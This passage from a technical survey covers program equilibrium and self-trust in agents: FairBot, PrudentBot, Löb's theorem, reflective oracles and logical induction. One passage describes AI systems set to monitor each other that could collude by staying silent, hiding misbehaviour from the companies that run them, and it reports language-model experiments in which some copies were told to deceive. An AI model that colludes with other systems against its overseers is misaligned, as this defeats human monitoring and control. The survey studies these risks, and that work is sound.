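NewBot accepts every successor that Bot would accept. It accepts Bot too, although Bot doesn't accept itself. But it still refuses some programs that seem perfectly reasonable. Payor's example is a program that accepts Y if it finds a proof *that a proof exists* that Y is good. To accept this program, NewBot would need T to prove that for every Y,

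□□new-good(Y) → □new-good(Y)

If Y refuses chocolate, this statement means that if T proves that T proves a contradiction, then T does prove one. By Löb's theorem, T could prove this only if it also proved its own inconsistency, which a theory that proves only true statements can't do. So NewBot refuses the program, even though the program is safe if T's proofs are correct. The program is much like a machine that acts on its assistant's report that a proof exists.

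Whether the new definition works also depends on the kind of goal. The chocolate goal works because any failure would happen at a particular point in the chain. Suppose instead that a program counted as good if it either pressed a button or handed over to a successor that was provably good in the same sense. Every program could then hand over to the next without any of them pressing the button.

The method works because the successor searches for a proof exactly where the first program requires one to exist. Payor called it brittle and said that someone had proposed the same idea 13 years earlier. Payor suspected that Löb's theorem causes trouble when a proof of fixed length has to show that proofs of every length can be trusted, and hoped that a better theory of self-knowledge would make such manual adjustments unnecessary.

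## Trust between programs that read each other's code (2004–2026)

A proof-based agent that builds a successor has to approve every choice the successor might make, and Löb's theorem prevents it from doing this for a successor as strong as itself. When two programs meet only once, each only has to establish how the other will treat it, and in this case the theorem helps equally strong programs cooperate.

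### Cooperating only with a copy

The standard test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a game theorist, describes it as a choice between raising your own payoff and raising the other player's. With the payoffs used earlier for an agent and its copy, defecting adds 1 to your own payoff and cooperating adds 2 to the other player's. Two cooperators therefore get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does, so players who know nothing about each other's reasoning both defect.

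In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before choosing. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other program stays the same. One such pair is two copies of a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The copies cooperate, so each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and trace it to earlier papers by R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard.

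CliqueBot is brittle. As Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other copy defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. If two companies wrote the same rule independently, their programs would almost certainly defect against each other. Giving CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents helps only with programs that somebody thought of in advance.

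### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues use proofs about behaviour instead of comparing code. Their program *FairBot* searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only true statements about these programs, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, since each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that they cooperate. Take two FairBots written in different ways, and let A be the claim that the first cooperates with the second, and B the claim that the second cooperates with the first. With □ again meaning "PA proves", PA proves each of these lines:

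1. □B → A and □A → B, by reading the two programs.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both claims yields a proof of each.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from the first two lines.
4. A and B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

A proof-based agent can't approve its equal as a successor because it would need to show, for every action the successor might take, including disastrous ones, that if the action is provably safe, then it is safe. The FairBots need this step from provable to true for only one sentence, which says that they cooperate. Their code justifies the step because finding a proof of cooperation makes them cooperate.

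The argument depends only on what the programs do, so FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate too. They can even use different theories of arithmetic, as long as the theories have enough in common.

This cooperation also counts as trust in the formal sense, for a suitable set of edits. Suppose the player who submitted one FairBot could replace the other FairBot with "always cooperate" or "always defect". The player has no reason to do either, because "always cooperate" would leave their payoff at 2 and "always defect" would lower it to 1.

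### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed *PrudentBot* to get the 3. PrudentBot cooperates only if it proves both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against a program that always defects.

| Opponent | FairBot's payoff | PrudentBot's payoff |
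|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 |
| Always cooperates | 2 | 3 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

Proving that FairBot defects against a constant defector requires a stronger theory than PA. FairBot defects because PA contains no proof that the defector cooperates. An inconsistent theory would contain such a proof, so showing that there is none requires showing that PA is consistent, which PA can't do. PrudentBot therefore adds the axiom that PA is consistent when it searches for a proof that its opponent defects against the constant defector. If it used PA alone for both searches, it couldn't cooperate with itself.

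The program needs to check how its opponent treats a constant defector, because without that check it would also cooperate with constant cooperators. Barasz and colleagues prove this for any program of this general kind that considers only how its opponent treats it, provided PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot.

They defend exploiting agents that always cooperate with the example of a cold virus. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, with a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody thinks they are obliged to go out and spread it in return.

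PrudentBot gains an extra point but loses some trust in the formal sense. A player who has submitted PrudentBot would raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by changing the other player's PrudentBot to "always cooperate". So two PrudentBots cooperate even though each player would rewrite the other's program if they could.

### Proofs of limited length

A FairBot that searches through every possible proof may never stop. Critch's version searches only for proofs of at most k symbols and defects if it finds none. A short proof might seem impossible, because each program would have to prove that the other proves that the first one proves, and so on.

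Critch's bounded form of Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots with the same large limit on proof length cooperate, because a short enough proof exists. Suppose a single proof in some theory shows that, for every k beyond some point, a certain sentence about k is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. The theorem implies that the sentence has such a proof for every large enough k. One general argument covers all values of k, and writing out a particular k takes only about log k symbols, so the proof's length grows much more slowly than k.

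Nobody knows how large the limit must be in practice. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem and suggests tabulating the smallest limit k at which simple pairs of programs cooperate. Critch had assumed that a theory can verify its own proofs efficiently. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved enough of this for one specific theory and had a computer check the whole argument.

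PrudentBot fares worse when its proof searches are limited in length. If both searches have the same limit of k symbols, it has to prove within k symbols that another search of that length fails. Whether such a short proof exists is related to the unsolved problem of whether a theory can prove in about k symbols that it has no contradiction of about that length. Duclaux and colleagues show that PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot if the short proofs exist, and defects against both if they don't.

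*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) collects cases where intuition about such programs fails. For example, CupodBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other if they can search long enough proofs, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

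Duclaux and colleagues solved, for their theory, the open problem of what happens when a FairBot meets a CupodBot with the same limit. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about them into a proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

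Duclaux and colleagues also found an error in one of Critch and colleagues' examples, a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, you defect". Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but it defects against every program once its limit is large enough. A proof that it defects would also prove the conditional, by showing that the "if" part is false. Finding that proof would make the program defect, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that it defects.

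### Payor's lemma

James Payor, whose chocolate problem replaced truth with provability, also found a simpler route to cooperation by proof. *Payor's lemma* says that if a theory proves □(□P → P) → P, then it proves P. Given that assumption, the theory proves each of these lines:

1. P → (□P → P), which holds for any sentence P.
2. □P → □(□P → P), because line 1 is provable.
3. □P → P, from line 2 and the assumption.
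4. □(□P → P), because line 3 is provable.
5. P, from line 4 and the assumption.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this one doesn't need a specially constructed self-referential sentence or use the fact that □P implies □□P.

To apply the lemma, let P be the claim that every program in a group cooperates, and suppose that each program cooperates if it proves □P → P. If □P → P is provable, every program finds a proof and cooperates, so P is true. The lemma assumes this implication, so P is provable and every program cooperates. The argument does not depend on the number of programs.

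A program that follows this rule needs no less evidence than FairBot, even though it proves only a conditional about cooperation, because by Löb's theorem any theory that proves the conditional also proves P. If the theory proves only true statements, the program never cooperates while another member of the group defects.

### Running the other program

A program can also predict its opponent's action by running the opponent's code, but if two programs start by running each other, neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates how the other program responds to it, then copies that response.

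When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05, a chain has 19 simulations on average and exceeds 100 in less than 1% of games. The innermost program cooperates without simulating, and every program above it copies that choice, so both players get 2.

Now suppose that one player submits a program that cooperates with probability c instead. Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, so the player who switched gets an average of

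1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c

With ε at 0.05, always defecting gives 1.1 and always cooperating gives 2. When ε is below one half, the payoff rises with c, so the player can't gain by switching. At ε = 0.6, always defecting would give 2.2, which is more than 2, so the equilibrium would fail.

Unlike FairBot, this program sometimes cooperates with a defector. Against a constant defector it gets 1 − ε on average, or 0.95 in the example. A smaller ε reduces that loss but lengthens the chains, which average 999 simulations when ε is 0.001. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions long running times as a weakness of the method.

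Simulation has a large practical advantage over proof. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving what a large neural network will output may be difficult or impossible, whereas anyone with a copy can run it.

A FairBot and an ε program can also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld studied such mixed pairs in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). If FairBot cooperates, the ε program will certainly cooperate, whether or not it runs a simulation. A proof that FairBot cooperates would therefore also give FairBot a proof that the ε program cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it follows that FairBot does cooperate, and so does the ε program.

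With three players, the original method can fail to stop. If every program simulates both of the others with probability 0.9, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so their number grows without limit. A program that instead simulates only one opponent, chosen at random, may be unable to tell whom to punish. For example, if player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, player 2 may have defected first or may have been punishing player 3.

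Cooper and colleagues let programs share a sequence of random numbers, which each program uses to calculate how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place. A program in round 4 runs all the others as if they were in rounds 1 to 3. Every simulation is in an earlier round than the program running it, so the process stops. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't produce every equilibrium that Tennenholtz's method can.

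### Reflective oracles

An agent that maximises expected utility needs the probability of each action its opponent might take, but a proof gives only a yes or no answer and one simulation gives only one sample. An equally powerful opponent needs the same information about the agent. No ordinary program can always calculate such probabilities, because the program being predicted could run the same calculation and then do the opposite.

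Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano showed in 2015 that an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle* avoids the contradiction. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program also queries the oracle. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer at random.

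A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle's answer is allowed to be random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

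Agents can have consistent beliefs about each other and still not cooperate. If they use the oracle to choose the best reply to each other, they reach ordinary equilibria, so both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A program can instead cooperate with the same probability as its opponent. It picks a random p between 0 and 1, queries the oracle about whether the opponent cooperates with probability greater than p, and cooperates if the answer is yes.

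If two programs simply match each other in this way, any shared probability of cooperation is consistent, including zero. Adding Oesterheld's ε removes this freedom. The shared probability c must then satisfy

c = ε + (1 − ε)c

and the only solution is c = 1.

In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Taylor used reflective oracles to study players who learn about each other over a long game. They constructed a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses of players whose beliefs range over the class. Each player can therefore start by assigning some probability to the others' actual strategies, which earlier theories had achieved only for small classes. A reflective oracle isn't computable, but programs can approximate the construction as closely as desired.

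### Seeing only part of the other program

Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, and answered "no, not yet". They considered the perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial part of their setup. A company dealing with another company's AI system may be able to question it but not inspect it, or may know only which developer made it.

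Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial information is useless if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player observes. A player could then replace any cooperating program with a defecting one that looks the same, so only the equilibria of the ordinary game remain. Testing a program on sample cases has the same weakness if the program can tell a test from the real encounter.

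They also used a set of eight programs to measure how much programs must know about each other to cooperate. Each program receives a signal about its opponent and cooperates if, given that signal, the probability that the opponent is one it would cooperate with is at least α. The *transparency* of a signal is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that it removes. With α at 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, both players defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation became an equilibrium at 0.48. With α at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough. Programs that required certainty could cooperate fully only with complete transparency.

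The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and the kind of signal. For example, with α at 0.5, the threshold was 0.07 instead of 0.14 when the signals were based on the similarity of the programs' code.

### Many equilibria, some of them unwelcome

Mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes that programs can sustain. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can reach any payoffs that players could get by randomising independently, provided that each player gets at least what it can guarantee itself, which is 1 here. Suppose that one program always cooperates with its partner, the other cooperates with probability 0.6, and each defects against any other program. The players get 1.2 and 2.4. The first player gets less, but if it switched to any other program, its partner would defect and it would get at most 1.

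No program is best against every opponent either. Barasz and colleagues show that for any two programs of FairBot's general kind that ever behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Their example, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with a program that always defects.

Duclaux and colleagues found three groups of equilibria among their eight programs under full transparency. Both players always cooperate in one group and always defect in another, and in the third they both cooperate with probability 11/18. The researchers also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs spread, and every population ended in full cooperation. This result depends on which programs are available, and with ten programs, 97.5 per cent of the populations reached full cooperation.

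People may not want the programs to cooperate. Some proposals for controlling AI systems have one system check another's work and report misbehaviour. If each system gains by reporting the other, but both do better when neither reports than when both do, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperating means staying silent. Duclaux and colleagues call this *collusion* and suggest that designers control how much such systems can learn about each other. Levine warns that agents that can read each other's code might collude against the people they work for in ways those people can't detect.

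The two aims conflict because the openness that lets one company's system rely on another's also lets the two systems rely on each other to hide something from both companies.

### Tests with language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write programs for such games. In the reading test, models received the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 per cent of the time when they scrambled every name in the code.

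This is much easier than FairBot's problem, because a constant cooperator doesn't read its opponent's code. An error rate of 12 per cent would also give programs many chances to exploit a reader that relied on its own judgement instead of a proof.

In the writing test, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other for ten rounds, then revised them after seeing the opponent's previous code and the results. Each of the ten runs went through ten versions of the programs, counting the first drafts. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Deceptive copies didn't do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of which types would spread, all-honest and all-deceptive populations were both stable.

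The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first round of writing and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and converged on variants of tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without reading any code, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether language models could reach the one-shot cooperation that FairBot achieves.

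## Self-trust with probabilities instead of proofs (2013–2017)

Löb's theorem helps two FairBots cooperate, but the shop's program still can't approve an equally strong successor by proof alone, because it can't prove that every order the successor might prove good really is good. If the programs use probabilities instead, and the successor places only orders it considers 95 per cent likely to be good, the first program only needs to expect about 95 per cent of them to be good. But it isn't obvious that a program can consistently believe this about a successor that calculates probabilities in the same way, since some of the sentences they assign probabilities to are about those same probabilities.

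### Knowing one's own probabilities, but not exactly

Tarski's theorem prevents a powerful language from defining truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is not true". In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that probability allows something close to what Tarski ruled out. In an excerpt that MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) reproduces, they explain that a language can still contain a symbol P for the probabilities that a system gives to the language's own sentences. These probabilities can satisfy the following rule for every sentence φ and all numbers a and b:

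if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

In words, if the probability of φ is strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it lies in that range. The system therefore knows its own probabilities to any finite precision, but may not know them exactly.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that presented the result, tests the rule on a sentence G, much like Tarski's: "I give this sentence a probability below 0.3."

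- If P(G) were below 0.3, the system would be certain that it was. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were above 0.3, the system would be certain of that and so certain that G was false. P(G) would then be 0.

Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) must be exactly 0.3. The system is certain that P(G) is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it gives a 30 per cent chance that P(G) is slightly below 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance that it is 0.3 or slightly above. If the rule used ≤ instead of <, the system would be certain that P(G) was at least 0.3 and therefore that G was false, which would again be a contradiction.

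The four researchers used a fixed-point theorem to prove that probabilities like these exist for all sentences at once. The proof doesn't show how to calculate them, and according to the post, the Löbian obstacle remained. Removing it would require finding probabilities that a computer could calculate and showing that a self-modifying agent could use them.

### Löb's theorem with a margin

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong considered what happens to Löb's theorem if "T proves Q" becomes "the system gives Q a probability of at least 0.99". The theorem would then be that if the system is certain of "if P(Q) is at least 0.99, then Q", it is certain of Q.

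This is false when Q is "0 = 1". The system gives Q a probability of 0, so by the reflection rule it is certain that P(Q) is below 0.99. An if–then sentence with a false "if" part is true, so the system is also certain of "if P(Q) is at least 0.99, then Q", even though it isn't certain of Q. A consistent theory like Peano arithmetic can't prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1, but this system can be certain that it doesn't give 0 = 1 a high probability.

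When probabilities replace proofs, the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails at the step from □L to □□L, which depends on a theory being able to prove that it has proved something. If P(L) is at least 0.951, the system can be certain only of a slightly weaker claim, for example that P(L) is at least 0.95. Suppose L is "if I give this sentence a probability of at least 0.95, then Q". The usual proof gives Q only when P(L) is at least 0.951, but proving L requires Q whenever P(L) is at least 0.95. The gap between these thresholds can be made arbitrarily small but not zero.

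This isn't yet trust. The system in Armstrong's example accepts "if P(0 = 1) is at least 0.99, then 0 = 1" only because it rules out the condition. An agent about to build a successor needs to know what will probably be true when the successor's probability *is* high.

The 2013 result doesn't supply this knowledge. It describes a single set of probabilities that never changes, so it can't show how today's beliefs should relate to those of a successor that has calculated for longer. Also, any coherent set of probabilities that satisfies the reflection rule must give probability zero to the general claim that it is coherent and satisfies the rule.

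### The button again

In the procrastination paradox, an agent forever leaves a button for its later selves to press. Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox also affects the 2013 system, "in almost the same form" as it affects systems based on proof.

Suppose an endless line of agents share one set of probabilities of this kind and know each other's code. Each agent waits if it assigns a probability of at least 0.99 to some later agent pressing the button. Otherwise, it presses the button itself.

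Suppose agent 5 gave a later press a probability below 0.99. Any press after agent 6 is also a press after agent 5, so agent 6 would also give a later press a probability below 0.99. By the reflection rule, agent 5 would be certain of this, and therefore certain that agent 6 would press. Agent 5 would then give a later press a probability of 1, which contradicts the assumption. So agent 5 gives it at least 0.99 and waits. The same argument applies to every agent, so nobody presses the button.

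These agents have accurate beliefs about their own probabilities but a false belief about the button. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds a similar failure in reflective oracles, the imaginary devices that programs can consult about each other's behaviour. An oracle can, without contradiction, assign probability 1 to the button eventually being pressed even if no agent presses it.

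Fallenstein suggested restricting the agents to goals for which actions taken late enough make little difference. Whether people have such goals is debatable. One participant in the discussion asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died out could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely.

### Prices for mathematical claims

A theory of self-trust also needs probabilities that a program can calculate and improve. In a 2014 MIRI report, Christiano suggested a tractable algorithm that relaxed the requirement of logical consistency. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described an algorithm with much stronger guarantees, including some about its own later probabilities.

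"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, the algorithm sets a price for each share, and anyone may buy or sell at that price. A price of 70 cents means a probability of 0.7. Meanwhile, a theorem-prover works through the consequences of a theory, such as Peano arithmetic, and adds the sentences it proves to a list.

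A *trader* is a program that takes in the prices each day and outputs what to buy and sell. It is *efficient* if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The possible values on a given day are the ones that the theorem-prover's list hasn't yet ruled out. A *logical inductor* is an algorithm whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

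For example, suppose a program can list positions far along in the decimal digits of pi, where no efficient method can predict the digits, and a tenth of the digits at these positions are 7s. If the algorithm kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents, a trader could sell one share for each position. It would collect 20 cents every time and pay out $1 one time in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents per share. This can't continue with a logical inductor, so its prices for such sentences must approach 10 cents, even though each sentence is already either true or false.

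This standard is weaker than the one in the usual Dutch book argument, which forbids any set of bets that is sure to lose. A bookmaker who knew the digits could always take money from someone who didn't. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only strategies that an efficient program could carry out, and they allow limited losses.

They proved that a logical inductor exists for any such theorem-prover. Their algorithm pools the orders of more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and looks for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices.

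Without this restriction, some traders would be unbeatable. One example is a trader that buys a share of the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" if the price is below 50 cents, and otherwise sells one. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the share pays a dollar, so the trader gains more than 50 cents. Otherwise the sentence is false, and the trader has sold a worthless share for at least 50 cents. But if the trader's orders vary continuously with the price, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells, and the algorithm can choose that price. When there is a new sentence of this kind each day, a logical inductor's prices for them approach 50 cents.

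Logical inductors can also partly learn that their own theory is consistent, which Gödel's theorem prevents proof-based agents from proving. They become almost certain that no contradiction can be proved within a given number of symbols, even if that number grows very quickly from day to day, but they never become completely certain that the theory has no contradiction at all. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, state the general rule that if the theory doesn't prove a sentence, the probability of that sentence settles below 1.

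### What today's prices imply about later prices

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a good reasoner to expect that its later beliefs about a hard problem would be more accurate than its current ones. In a talk about the algorithm, Critch (2016) said that it learns to "trust itself" because it assigns high probability to its own predictions being accurate.

One theorem concerns averages. For each day n, let Xₙ be a quantity between 0 and 1 that an efficient program can specify, and let m be a later day, such as 2n. Then

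Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ))

where Eₙ is the expected value calculated from day n's prices, and ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. Today's estimate is close to what today's prices predict the later estimate will be. For a sentence, this means that today's price is close to the expected later price.

Suppose the two differed, and a share in φ cost 60 cents today while a promise to pay its price on a later day cost 70 cents. A trader could buy the share and sell the promise for a profit of 10 cents. On the later day, it could sell the share and use the money to pay what it promised. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could make unlimited profits, so in a logical inductor the gaps must shrink towards zero.

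The self-trust theorem concerns what to believe if the later probability turns out to be high. Roughly, given that the later probability of a sentence exceeds p, today's probability should be at least about p. The exact theorem replaces "exceeds p" with a weight w that rises gradually:

- w is 0 if the later price is p or less.
- w is 1 if the later price is at least p + δ, for some small δ.
- In between, w rises in a straight line.

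Contract A pays w dollars if φ is true and nothing otherwise, while contract B pays w dollars either way. The theorem is that today's price for A is at least about p times today's price for B. The ratio of A's price to B's acts as a conditional probability of φ, where w measures how fully the condition is met.

Take p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, and suppose today's prices imply a 40 per cent chance that φ will later cost 50 cents, a 20 per cent chance of 75 cents and a 40 per cent chance of 90 cents. The weights for these prices are 0, 0.5 and 1, so B should cost

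0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.5

dollars. By the self-trust theorem, A should then cost at least about 35 cents. If it costs only 24 cents, a trader can buy one A for 24 cents and sell seven-tenths of a B for 35 cents, which leaves it with 11 cents.

On the later day, the trader can calculate w from the new price. Contract A will then pay exactly as much as w shares in φ, so the trader sells w shares and uses the payout from A to cover whatever it owes on them. The trader also pays 0.7w dollars on the part of B that it sold.

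| Later price of φ | w | Trader receives for w shares | Trader pays on B | Total, with the first 11 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 cents |
| 75 cents | 0.5 | 37.5 cents | 35 cents | 13.5 cents |
| 90 cents | 1 | 90 cents | 70 cents | 31 cents |

The trader never loses on the later day because w is above zero only when φ costs more than 70 cents. An efficient trader that repeatedly found such mispricing would exploit the market.

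### Why the condition has to be gradual

In this trade, the number of shares the trader sells on the later day depends on that day's price. A sharp threshold would make this number jump from 0 to 1 as the price passed 70 cents, but the definition of a trader doesn't allow such jumps.

A theorem with a sharp threshold would also be false. Let K be the sentence "the later price of this sentence will be 70 cents or less". If the later price is above 70 cents, K is false, so today's probability for K given that condition should be 0, but the theorem would require it to be at least 0.7.

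The algorithm can't avoid the problem by ruling out a later price above 70 cents. It would then be almost certain that K was true, so K would cost nearly $1 today, even though today's prices implied a later price of at most 70 cents. This would contradict the theorem about averages. Instead, the later price will be very close to 70 cents, and today's prices imply about a 30 per cent chance that it will be slightly above. The gradual weight makes this harmless, because at a later price of 70.1 cents, w is only 0.01 and A and B are both worth almost nothing.

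### Comparison with Trust and Reflection

The self-trust theorem has the same form as Dorst's principle of Simple Trust, with the later self as the expert. Dorst meant the principle as a condition that a person's credences may or may not satisfy. A logical inductor satisfies an approximate version because its prices can't be exploited. The later self has spent longer calculating but, unlike Dorst's usual experts, needn't have seen anything new in the world.

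By itself, a condition of this form isn't enough to make delegation worthwhile, as the bet with three possible payoffs showed. But Garrabrant and colleagues also proved a stronger result, in which contract A's price is close to the expected value of w times the later price of φ. In the example, that is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.435

dollars, which is comfortably above the minimum of 35 cents. The same result holds for quantities as well as sentences, so it also gives an approximate form of Total Trust.

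A logical inductor also comes close to satisfying van Fraassen's Reflection principle. No expert that is unsure of its own credences can satisfy Reflection exactly, but a logical inductor's uncertainty about its own prices shrinks over time, so an approximate version can hold.

The counterexamples to Reflection don't arise in the market Garrabrant and colleagues set up. The theorem-prover never removes a sentence from its list, so nothing corresponds to forgetting what you had for dinner. The later prices come from the same unexploitable algorithm as the earlier ones, so nothing corresponds to taking LSQ, the drug that makes people believe they can fly. If someone could tamper with the later prices, the theorems would no longer apply.

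### No guarantee for any particular day

All these guarantees concern what happens as n grows without limit. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a million days. The self-trust theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. If the shop's program used a logical inductor to decide whether to leave this Thursday's order until Thursday, the theorem wouldn't show that its beliefs on Thursday would be reliable.

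Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how quickly the prices improve are poor, that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, and that it doesn't choose which questions to think about. They describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". That seems fair, although practical systems might have similar properties much sooner.

The theorems are also about beliefs, but an agent with accurate beliefs about itself can still choose badly. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* showed this for the 2013 system. Let H be the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 0.1". An agent can take option A, which pays 10 if H is false and nothing if H is true, or option B, which pays 5. By the reflection rule, P(H) is exactly 0.1, so H is false and A would pay 10.

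But the agent may be certain that it will choose B. It then gives choosing A a probability of zero, so the rule puts almost no limit on what it believes would follow from that choice. It can consistently believe that if it chose A, H would probably be true and A would be worth less than 5. With that belief, it chooses B, as it predicted, and gets 5 instead of 10.

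## From trusting later beliefs to trusting later actions (2018)

Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a logical inductor doesn't, in the long run, expect its later estimates to be too high or too low on average. Before the shop's program can leave Thursday's order to its Thursday run, it also has to expect that run to pick a good action. An agent's estimates can be unbiased about each action and still be badly wrong about whichever one it picks.

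### Paying to avoid one's own choice

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a buyer who follows causal decision theory (CDT). On Sunday, a seller predicts which of two boxes, if either, he will buy, and puts $3 in each box she expects him not to buy. On Tuesday, she offers him the boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

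By Tuesday the buyer can't affect what is in the boxes. The seller left at most one of them empty, so the buyer must think that at least one has a 50% or higher chance of holding money. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, so he buys one. But whichever box he buys holds money only a quarter of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average.

On Monday the seller offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will otherwise buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

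His beliefs about either particular box need not change between Monday and Tuesday. If he is equally likely to buy either, and the seller's only mistakes are to predict the wrong box, each box has an even chance of holding money on both days. But the box he buys has only a one in four chance of holding money. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) on Monday would also pay if it knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday.

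A defender of CDT might say that the buyer should toss a coin so that the seller can't predict his choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that orthodox CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the better-looking box, and that a seller who saw him do so could empty both boxes.

### Eisenstat's theorem

Sam Eisenstat proved a limited theorem about when an agent that uses a logical inductor will trust its own later actions. A forum author called Diffractor published the proof in 2018 and explained what stops the theorem from being extended. The subject was new, and even in 2025 Demski and colleagues wrote that most work on tiling had been about agents that reason logically.

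Eisenstat's agent chooses action 0 or action 1 on every turn, forever. In the shop, 0 could mean ordering from supplier A that Thursday, and 1 from supplier B. A known formula gives every infinite sequence of actions a utility between 0 and 1. Later actions matter less and less, so a long enough initial sequence determines the utility to within any chosen margin.

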